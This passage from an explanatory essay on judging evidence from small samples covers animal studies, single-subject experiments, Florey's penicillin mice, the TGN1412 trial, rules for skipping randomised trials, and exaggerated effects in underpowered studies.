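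Researchers can instead ask how common the effect must be for every animal tested to show it. Fries and Maris allow each animal's test a 5% chance of a false positive. Their minimum is the share of the population at which all the tests would succeed just 5% of the time. Apart from the allowance for false positives, this is the same calculation as the limit on unseen exceptions, applied to the animals that show the effect rather than those that don't. The table compares their minimum with the results of a flat prior, which are calculated as if each animal's result were correct.

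| Animals, all showing the effect | Fries and Maris's minimum share | Probability that most animals have it, flat prior | Probability that the next animal has it, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 18% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 34% | 93.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 53% | 98.4% | 86% |
| 9 | 70% | 99.9% | 91% |

By the single-draw majority rule, which assumes a flat prior, finding the effect in one animal gives a 75% probability that most animals have it, and finding it in a second raises that to 87.5%. The two results rule out only shares below 18%, which is a lower bound and not an estimate of the true share. Suppose instead that a neuroscientist was already 90% sure that monkeys are all alike in this respect, and thought the effect was as likely to be in all of them as in none. After two animals, the neuroscientist would be 93% sure that all monkeys have it.

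Fries and Maris would require five animals for any claim about the species, because they consider it useless to show that an effect occurs in some minimum proportion of the species if that minimum is below one half. For most studies they recommend publishing results from a single animal and describing them as such, which would at least halve the number of animals used. One animal is enough to prove that something exists, and they give the example of a talking dog, since an editor would need to see only one to accept the report.

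Jean Laurens, who works at the same Frankfurt institute as Fries, defends using a second monkey and recommends adding a third. In *The statistical power of three monkeys*, Laurens (2022) assumes that most animals would give a typical result and a few would give a misleading one because of unusual anatomy, an odd strategy or a misplaced electrode. The table shows how often different rules lead to the wrong conclusion in two of his examples. In the first, 90% of animals are typical and the others all give the same misleading result. In the second, 80% are typical and each of the others gives one of three misleading results.

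| Rule for accepting a result | Wrong, 90% typical | No conclusion, 90% typical | Wrong, 80% typical | No conclusion, 80% typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Two animals that agree | 1% | 18% | 1.5% | 34.5% |
| Two agreeing animals out of three | 2.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

A laboratory can use fewer animals by testing a third animal only when the first two disagree. The error rates are the same as when it always tests three, and in the first example the laboratory would need 2.18 animals on average.

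Laurens accepts Fries and Maris's mathematics. Because he leaves out false positives, he calculates that a result found in two animals applies to at least 22% of monkeys, and he thinks it is worth knowing that a result is at least this common and not a freak. However, his low error rates depend on assuming that 80% or 90% of monkeys are typical, which two or three monkeys cannot establish. In another of his examples, 40% of animals have one trait and 40% another, and he counts finding either as correct, even though a reader who took the result to describe most monkeys would be wrong. A second monkey is therefore a good check against a misplaced electrode or an abnormal animal, but researchers need other evidence to know how alike monkeys' brains are.

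### Trained animals and willing friends

Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think, often ask whether an animal can do something at all. *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Counting Ability* trained three monkeys to touch the pattern at a given position in a series, from first to sixth. To pass each stage, a monkey had to get at least 85% right in five consecutive daily sessions. One monkey needed 674 trials for the first stage and 1,785 for the next. All three completed every stage within three months, which is strong evidence that some rhesus monkeys can learn the task. Three monkeys are too few to show how quickly the species typically learns it, or whether it learns faster than another species. According to *Replication and Reproducibility in Primate Cognition Research*, study populations are small, and independent replications are rare and limited to a few species.

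People who experiment on themselves can extend their results in a similar way. Slime Mold Time Mold's *N=1*, a science blog post, notes that someone can become almost as certain as they like about whether a diet affects them, but will learn little about its effect on others. It recommends recruiting a few friends, for a total of two to ten people. Five people are enough to show whether everyone responds alike or some respond strongly and others not at all. The bloggers say they prepared their all-potato diet trial this way, starting with published cases and a few friends.

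Three people who each try a treatment on random days for a week provide 21 observations, as the post says. But if people respond very differently, those observations predict anyone else's response little better than three would. The friends are also not a random sample, and people who lost weight on potatoes are more likely to have written about it. The post also treats two people who took potassium without side effects as much more reassuring than one. By the usual 5% test, two such cases are still compatible with side effects in up to 78% of people, compared with 95% after one.

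*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes how to use a hierarchical model, like the one for Goodman's bags of marbles, to combine a series of such experiments. Suppose one friend sleeps 40 minutes longer on a supplement, with a standard error of 20 minutes, while the average gain is 10 minutes and τ is also 20 minutes. The model gives the friend's own result and the average equal weight, so its estimate for that friend is 25 minutes. With only a few friends, the right weights would be very uncertain.

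### Selective reporting, unusual subjects and learning

Ince and colleagues argue that small-N studies are harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. A researcher who keeps trying new analyses on pure noise will find a significant group average after about 20 attempts, but would need about 8,000 to find one analysis that gives significant results in each of three people. This protection depends on reporting everyone tested, and a laboratory that tests only a few people can easily leave out those who spoil the pattern. If a laboratory tests ten people for a nonexistent effect and reports only those with significant results, it will have at least two to report 9% of the time.

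Leipold and Moffat (2025), in *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity*, suggest analysing the first participant, publicly registering the expected result, and only then testing the others. They also recommend showing every participant's data. Readers can check whether a study reports more successes than its statistical power makes likely. *Implications of “Too Good to Be True” for Replication* simulated a published experiment on 39 people, assuming its reported results were true, and found that all seven tests succeeded together in only 16% of simulations. Similarly, if the test on each person has a power of 80%, a study of five people should succeed in all five only about a third of the time. A laboratory that reports unanimous results every time is probably leaving something out, unless its tests are much more powerful than that.

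The few people studied may also be unusual. If odd behaviour, odd anatomy and technical errors each affect 5% of cases, about one case in seven is misleading. Some studies deliberately choose unusual people, such as practised observers. Smith and Little defend using them to study the limits of the visual system, which inexperienced people may not reach. The conclusion then applies to what people can see after practice, so a road-sign designer would still need to test ordinary drivers.

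Some effects, such as learning a rule for the first time, cannot be repeated in the same person. Smith and Little concede that larger samples are appropriate when observation changes what the researcher is studying, or when each person can provide only a little data. Leipold and Moffat explain that averaging many brain scans reduces the noise only if the brain stays the same between them, but learning changes it.

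Some researchers propose scanning each person several times before training starts, to show how much the results vary without any learning. They also recommend studying skills that develop over weeks or months, which leaves time for many scans. One study they describe followed three people through three months of practice at a memory task, scanning each person in more than 20 sessions.

Researchers can also start training different people at different times. Suppose each of three people begins on a day chosen at random from ten, and each person's performance jumps that day. If the training had no effect, the chance of all three jumps matching the start days would be one in a thousand. This shows that the training works for these three people, but not whether another method would have worked better for them. Someone who has learned a skill by one method cannot start afresh with another, so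 comparing methods requires different people for each. The more people differ in how they learn, the more of them the researcher needs.

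## Judging a striking result from a few cases

If all four animals given a treatment survive, how strongly the result supports the treatment depends less on the number of animals than on what would have happened to them without it.

### Eight mice in Oxford

On 25 May 1940, the pathologist Howard Florey and his colleagues at the University of Oxford injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococcus bacteria and gave four of them penicillin, then an impure and little-studied extract of mould. Norman Heatley, the biochemist who had worked out how to extract it, stayed to watch. According to his account in the National WWII Museum's *penicillin fact sheet* (2017), all four untreated mice were dead by 3:45 the next morning, while the treated mice were alive. Heatley wrote in his journal, "It really looks as if penicillin may be of practical importance."

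If penicillin did nothing, the probability of such a clean split would be 1/70, or 1.4%, by Fisher's exact test, the same as for the two globes. That is respectable but not overwhelming evidence.

The test uses only the eight mice, but Florey's team also knew that the dose of bacteria was normally fatal. Suppose 2% of untreated mice were known to survive it. The probability that four mice would all survive by luck is then 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016.

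| Survival rate without treatment | Chance that four out of four survive anyway |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 16 |
| 20% | 1 in 625 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 6,250,000 |

The 2% survival rate is only a supposition, but the team's later experiments came close to it. By 1 July, 38 of the 39 untreated mice had died. Thirty-nine mice are too few to determine the rate exactly, and allowing for that uncertainty with a flat prior raises the chance of four mice surviving by luck to about 1 in 27,000. The same method gives 1 in 126 when based on only the first four untreated mice.

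One of the treated mice died after two days. The University of Oxford's *Penicillin* says that the treated mice survived for days to weeks, and the University of Oxford's *The Discovery of Penicillin* mentions one that lived for five weeks. Counting the mouse that died after two days as a failure weakens Fisher's result from 1/70 to 1/14, which most researchers would not call significant. With a known survival rate of 2%, three or more survivors out of four would still occur by luck only about once in 32,000 experiments. The experiment showed that penicillin could hold off the infection, but not that those doses cured it. *The Discovery of Penicillin* adds that nobody thought the experiment needed statistics.

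Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a control group cannot improve the evidence when the outcome without treatment is certain, such as death within a short time. One of the paper's affiliations is a company that makes defibrillators, which doctors use in such cases. The argument is nearly right for the mice, but the untreated ones showed that the bacteria were lethal that day. When the team repeated the experiment two days later, one of the four untreated mice survived. If the culture had been too weak to kill any of the eight mice on the first day, an experimenter without controls might have credited the drug.

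None of this showed that penicillin was safe for other species. It is toxic to guinea pigs, and Florey said it would have been "just another chemical curiosity" if it had been toxic to people too.

### Six volunteers in London

In March 2006, eight healthy men at a London hospital took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Within hours all six were gravely ill and their organs began to fail, though all survived. The two men on placebo stayed well.

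There are 28 ways to choose which two of eight men stay well, so Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%. By that measure the evidence is weaker than that from the mice. Yet nobody thought the reactions might be a coincidence, because healthy young men almost never suffer organ failure on any given day. Even if one in 10,000 did, the probability of it happening to all six would be one in a trillion trillion.

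That number is valid only if the men would have fallen ill independently. A contaminated batch or a dosing error would have harmed all six at once, and either is far more probable than six coincidences. The placebo group could rule out the hospital's food but not a contaminated vial. The British medicines regulator therefore had to examine the batch and the dosing records. It found no fault with either and concluded that the drug itself was the most likely cause.

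One volunteer's reaction would have been enough to justify stopping the trial. Suppose the doctors had thought there was a 1% chance that the drug would cause such a reaction in nearly everyone. If a collapse was 10,000 times more probable with a dangerous drug than with a harmless one, a single collapse would have raised that chance to 99%. But staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, too close together for one man's reaction to protect the others. An expert group later recommended dosing volunteers one at a time and watching each before dosing the next. Monkeys had tolerated a dose about 500 times larger, so the trial also showed that a conclusion about one species can be badly wrong for another.

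### A rule for doing without randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so only luck and the treatment can make the groups differ. Doctors accepted insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia and stitches for large wounds without such trials. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues looked for what these cases have in common. They suggest that an effect is very probably real if the outcome is more than ten times as common with the treatment as without it and chance would produce the difference less than 1% of the time.

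Their simplest example is a child with a bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count those periods as half a success rather than none, to avoid dividing by zero:

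rate ratio = (1/1)/(0.5/720) = 1,440

If the bead was going to come out by itself at some point, the chance that it would do so in those ten seconds is about 1/720. This single case therefore satisfies both conditions. It does not show whether the method works for other children, but in a series of 19 cases, the method worked in 15.

A slower effect is harder to establish. Suppose a port-wine stain, a kind of birthmark, has not changed for ten years and then improves in the three months after laser treatment. Glasziou and colleagues compare one improvement in three months with half an improvement in 120 months, which gives a ratio of 80, and call the case relatively convincing. But it doesn't meet their own condition on chance. There are 40 three-month periods in the ten years before treatment, so a change that came at random would have a 1 in 41 chance (2.4%) of falling in the treated period.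 A second patient with the same history would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,681.

The threshold of ten protects against hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. For a hidden factor to make a useless treatment look ten times better, it must raise the recovery rate at least tenfold and be at least ten times as common among the treated. A factor that raises recovery twentyfold and is present in 60% of treated patients and 3% of the others meets both conditions, but it would make the treatment look only 7.9 times better. Factors that powerful are rare, and doctors would usually know about them. By contrast, the misleading early evidence about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene showed ratios of only about two.

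The rule works best when doctors can predict what would happen without treatment. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions from stable ones, such as a lodged bead, through progressive ones, such as cataracts, to those that fluctuate or come in episodes, such as eczema and migraine. They put events that may never happen, such as a stroke, last. If a patient takes a pill and has no stroke that year, that is almost no evidence that the pill works.

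The Oxford mouse experiment fails the rule if judged only on its own data. Counting half a survivor among the four untreated mice gives a ratio of 8, and Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 1.4%. If the survival rate without treatment is known to be 2%, the ratio is 50 and the experiment passes easily.

### When an anecdote is good evidence

Most medical anecdotes are more like a migraine that goes away than like the bead. One writer on an online forum gives the example of somebody whose arthritis disappears after they start eating only meat. This is weak evidence because arthritis often eases by itself. But the writer objects to dismissing all anecdotes for this reason, and gives their own. After more than ten years of body odour, they scrubbed their armpits with concentrated vinegar, hoping to kill the bacteria responsible, and the smell went away. It returned slightly a few days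 later, and a second scrub removed it.

The writer argues that an anecdote is strong evidence when no other reasonable explanation exists. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so Glasziou and colleagues' method gives a rate ratio of 7,300 for a change within one day. The smell also returned and disappeared again, which makes a coincidence even less likely. As the writer recognises, this doesn't show that vinegar works for other people or that it worked by killing bacteria.

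A few cases can strongly support even a probabilistic effect, although a reader replied that such reasoning is sound when a cause nearly always produces its effect but that probabilistic effects require a large sample. Suppose that a drug saves only half of the mice that receive it, and 2% survive without it. Each survivor gives a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.02, or 25, in favour of the drug, and each death gives a ratio of 0.50/0.98, or 0.51. Two survivors and two deaths together favour the drug by 163 to 1.

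Suppose that a pill cures every cold within a week, but 90% of colds clear up within a week anyway. Each recovery then has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ten recoveries in a row favour the pill by less than 3 to 1, and it would take 44 to reach 100 to 1. A few successes are therefore persuasive when success is rare without the treatment, whether or not the treatment always works.

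The same reader's other objection, that a biased sample always does harm, is harder to answer. If a million people try useless remedies and each has one chance in 720 of a well-timed coincidence, about 1,400 of them will have a story as good as the one about the bead. People who try a remedy know how many others they have tried, but someone who reads about it online usually does not. Glasziou and colleagues make the same point about doctors, who are more likely to report their successes. The series of 19 children was therefore worth collecting, even though the first case had passed both tests.

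### What became of very large effects

Glasziou and colleagues' list of accepted treatments contains only successes. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, started instead from trials that had reported very large effects and looked at what later trials found. They used the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews that combine medical trials. They called an effect very large if its odds ratio (the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it) was statistically significant and at least 5.

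The database held 85,002 comparisons, and in 9.7% of them the first published trial found a very large effect. Pereira and colleagues examined a random sample of 250 of these comparisons, and another 250 in which the very large effect appeared only in a later trial.

| Where the very large effect appeared | Became smaller when combined with other trials | Median odds ratio in that trial | Median odds ratio in all trials combined |
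|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 90% | 11.88 | 4.20 |
| Later trial | 98% | 10.02 | 2.60 |

These trials were small. In the first trials with very large effects, a median of 18 patients had the outcome. John Ioannidis said in the Los Angeles Times article *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) that large effects in such small samples are more likely to be due to chance. Only 46 of the 500 topics still had a very large effect, with a probability below 0.1% of arising by chance, once other trials were included. None of the 46 concerned deaths. In the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found one treatment with a large, well-supported effect on mortality, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing.

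Some shrinkage was inevitable, because selecting the largest results also selects those most inflated by chance. An effect can also shrink without disappearing. If half of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 92% of treated patients do, and a ratio of 4.20 means that 81% do. Those recovery rates are only 1.8 and 1.6 times the untreated rate, so neither result would have come near the threshold of ten. The shrinkage is a good reason to distrust large odds ratios in small trials, but it does not directly test the rule.

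A closer test came in 2016. *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, by Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, examined small trials in which the treatment had changed the risk of an outcome at least fivefold and which a large trial had later checked. The team included Ioannidis as well as Peter McCulloch, who had helped write the original rule. Only 44 cases qualified. The large trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and no significant effect in the same direction in 19. The team concluded that a very large effect is not a reliable sign that further trials are unnecessary.

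Their figures also show the benefit of a stricter standard for ruling out chance. When chance alone had a probability below 0.1% of producing the small trial's result, the large trial confirmed the direction of the effect in 19 of 21 cases. By subtraction, it did so in only 6 of the other 23. The 44 cases are not typical of treatments in general, because doctors organise large trials when they are still in doubt. The sample therefore leaves out treatments whose effects are obvious, such as stitches for closing wounds.

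### Significant results from noisy studies

Andrew Gelman and the biostatistician John Carlin explained in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) why noisy studies overestimate effects. One of their examples is a 2007 paper by the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, which used a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans. Parents whom interviewers rated very attractive were 8 percentage points more likely than other parents to have a daughter. The standard error was 3.3 points, so the result was 2.4 standard errors from zero and statistically significant.

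Most known influences on the sex of babies change the share of girls by about one percentage point at most. If a study's standard error is 3.3 points, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 3.3, or about 6.5 points. If the true difference is one point, every significant estimate must be at least 6.5 times the true difference or have the wrong sign. The table shows what would happen if researchers repeated this study many times.

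| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 46% | 77 times |
| 1 point | 6% | 20% | 7.8 times |
| 3 points | 15% | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 10 points | 86% | Almost none | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin call a wrong sign a *type S error* and an exaggerated size a *type M error*. Three thousand people was far too small a sample here, though it would be very large for most purposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, a study would need about 39,000 births in each group. In the bottom row of the table, the noise is the same, but the problem nearly disappears because the effect is large.

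A prior can correct the exaggeration. If a biologist's prior for the difference, before seeing the survey, was centered on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, then weighting the prior and the survey by their precisions gives a posterior mean of 0.2 points. The probability that attractive parents have more daughters rises from 50% to 64%. The significant result of 8 points therefore provides slightly less evidence than one random draw from a population of two types.

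The biologist Kent Holsinger doubts that Bayesian methods help much. In simulations on Uncommon Ground, he compared two groups of ten whose averages differed by 0.05 standard deviations. With a wide prior, 39 of 1,000 intervals excluded zero, and 18 of those had the wrong sign. He then tried a prior suited to small effects. When the true difference was 0.2, this prior reduced the number of intervals that excluded zero from 62 to 22. The share of those with the wrong sign barely changed, at about one in ten, but their number fell from seven to two. When the difference was 0.05, no intervals excluded zero, which is the right result for such small, noisy samples.

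In 2013 the psychologist Katherine Button and colleagues applied this reasoning to a whole field in *Power failure*, which covered 730 neuroscience studies from 49 reviews published in 2011. They took each review's combined estimate as the true effect and calculated that the median study had 21% power. At that power, a significant result is weak evidence that an effect exists, because it occurs 21% of the time if the effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 4, compared with 16 at 80% power. If one hypothesis in five is true, a significant result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 20% to about 50% in a study with 21% power, and to 80% in a study with 80% power.

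In 2017 Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the same 730 studies and found that power differed greatly between branches of neuroscience. It was particularly low in studies that looked for the effects of single genes, while other branches had many studies with adequate power. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues used brain scans of about 50,000 people to test the common practice of correlating features of the brain with traits such as intelligence. The typical study of this kind had scanned about 25 people. In a sample that small, a measured correlation can be off by about 0.5 in either direction, and the largest correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate was 0.16.

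Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, compared 175 small trials of COVID-19 treatments with 46 large ones. On average, the odds ratios were 15% more favourable to the treatment in the small trials, and 19% more favourable in small trials that appeared in or before the year of the first large one. For plasma from recovered patients, the estimated reduction in the odds of death was 22% in 29 small trials combined and 1% in nine large ones. Small trials of some other drugs came much closer to the large-trial results. For corticosteroids, the estimated reduction was 9% in eleven small trials combined and 11% in the large trial, although the small trials alone could not establish that there was a reduction.

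### The runner with a backpack

Researchers sometimes count a small sample in their favour, arguing that if the result was significant despite so few participants, the effect must be especially strong. This has become known as the backpack fallacy. A runner who covers a mile in a good time while carrying a heavy backpack must be very fast without it, and researchers who make this argument treat a noisy study as the same kind of handicap. In a 2023 blog post, Gelman discussed a paper with this argument in a footnote. He called the argument a major fallacy that even leading researchers fall for.

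The comparison fails because a stopwatch measures the runner accurately, whereas estimates from a noisy study are erratic and journals tend to publish only the significant ones. More noise makes a real effect less likely to reach significance, but it also raises the size an estimate must reach to count as significant. With twice the standard error, the study of attractive parents would have needed a difference of at least 13 points for significance, instead of 6.5. Gelman and the psychologist Eric Loken had earlier criticised the related belief that measurement error always makes effects look smaller. It usually does in large samples, but it can make the significant results from small samples look larger.

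One reader of the post defended part of the argument with a simulation. They drew the true averages of many groups from a very wide distribution, simulated studies of different sizes, and compared pairs of studies with nearly the same p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect). At a p-value of 0.01, the study with 16 people per group had a larger true effect than the study with 1,024 per group over 95% of the time.

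The result is correct. A p-value of 0.01 requires a difference of only about 0.11 standard deviations in the larger study and nearly 1 in the smaller one. The smaller study's estimate may be exaggerated, but it would have to be exaggerated ninefold for the true effect to be as small as the larger study's. Such exaggeration was rare in this simulation because half of the true differences were larger than two standard deviations.

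In a field where effects are small, the conclusion reverses. If true differences are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimate of nearly 1 from the smaller study is almost all luck, and the bigger study will have the larger true effect, in the direction reported, about 78% of the time. The reader acknowledged that their simulation also left out unpublished failures and the freedom to try several analyses, both of which make small studies look better than they are.

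The same reader asked whether the argument would be sound if someone weighed elephants and amoebas on an accurate scale. It would, because weighing eight of them would give a tiny p-value that only an enormous difference in weight could explain. A small sample counts in favour of a large effect when readers already know that the noise is low and that large effects are common.

### Questions that the available data cannot settle

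A researcher whose study is too noisy can usually plan a larger one, but sometimes there are no more cases to add. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, contrasts two cancers. Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia is common enough in children that doctors could run randomised trials comparing treatments that were already good. Doctors recognise the other cancer only a handful of times a year worldwide. The leading authority on it chose one patient's treatments from first principles and a few case reports, and could not say whether the disease was untreatable or nobody had yet found the right drug.

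Lewis argues in *Reality is often underpowered* that many social questions resemble the rare cancer. A trial that randomised countries would have only about 200 units, even if every government agreed to let a coin toss decide whether it adopted a policy. Countries also differ greatly in wealth, education and much else, so with about 100 in each group, randomisation can easily leave the groups unbalanced in something that affects the outcome more than the policy does.

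Suppose that economic growth over some period has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across countries, and that a policy adds 0.3 points. In an experiment with 100 countries in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.42 points. The experiment would have an 11% chance of a significant result, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 3.4 on average. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 1,600 countries in each group.

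Lewis accepts that such data can reveal very large effects, but he expects most of those to be obvious already. A study of social movements might confirm that they grow faster when members tell other people about them, but leave everything less obvious uncertain. He thinks good forecasters in these areas weigh many loosely related pieces of evidence, often without being able to explain how. *Much ado about something*, a 2021 response in a debate about trials of measures against COVID-19, goes further and argues that an uninformative trial can be worse than none, because many people treat any randomised trial as unquestionable. But the harm comes from how people read the trial, since a wide interval reported honestly still gives some information about how large the effect could be.

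His argument applies to modest effects. If only 5% of patients survived the rare cancer and a new drug cured the first three who took it, the probability of all three surviving by luck would be 1 in 8,000. The authority could not have compared two drugs whose effects differ slightly, but she would not have needed a large trial to recognise a cure. Policies, too, can sometimes be studied without comparing whole countries. A government that can introduce a scheme village by village may have thousands of villages to compare, although results from one country are weak evidence of how the scheme would work in another.

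### Reading the next striking result

*Ultrasound‐Guided Stellate Ganglion Block in Fibromyalgia* (2026) reports a trial of injections near a cluster of nerves in the neck for people with chronic widespread pain. The injections improved patients' scores by more than 1.5 standard deviations compared with a sham procedure. A reader judging this result can first consider how such patients would do without the injections. Their pain fluctuates, so many will improve anyway, like the patient who entered a trial on a day when her blood pressure was high. The sham group should improve for the same reason, but with few patients the two groups may not improve equally. Florey's untreated mice, by contrast, almost always died within a day.

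It also helps to compare the effect with those of similar treatments. The paper reports that duloxetine, a standard drug for the condition, usually improves scores by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, and that procedures for chronic pain rarely exceed 1.0. In a trial with 20 people in each group, a difference must be about 0.64 or more to be statistically significant. A reader can calculate this threshold from the group sizes alone, before looking at the result. If the treatment is only as good as duloxetine, any significant result from a trial of that size must overestimate its effect.

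How far to trust a striking result also depends on who judged the outcome and what they knew. The injections can cause a drooping eyelid, so some patients may have guessed that they had received the real treatment. Because patients reported their own pain, such a guess could have affected their scores, whereas it could not have affected whether a mouse survived or a bead moved. The paper acknowledges this problem and says the benefit will probably be more modest in ordinary practice.

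The reader should also find out how many treatments, outcomes and analyses the researchers tried, and how far the result is beyond the usual threshold. Four survivals with a probability of one in six million would be remarkable even if a thousand laboratories had each tested a different mould.

Repeating the experiment separates the two kinds of result most clearly, provided that the repeat is informative. Florey's team needed only two days and ten more mice to repeat theirs, and all six treated mice survived. If the first study had a power of 21%, a repeat of the same size would fail about four times in five even if the effect were real, so its failure would show very little. To check such a result, a researcher has to plan a much larger study, using an estimate of the effect from another source.
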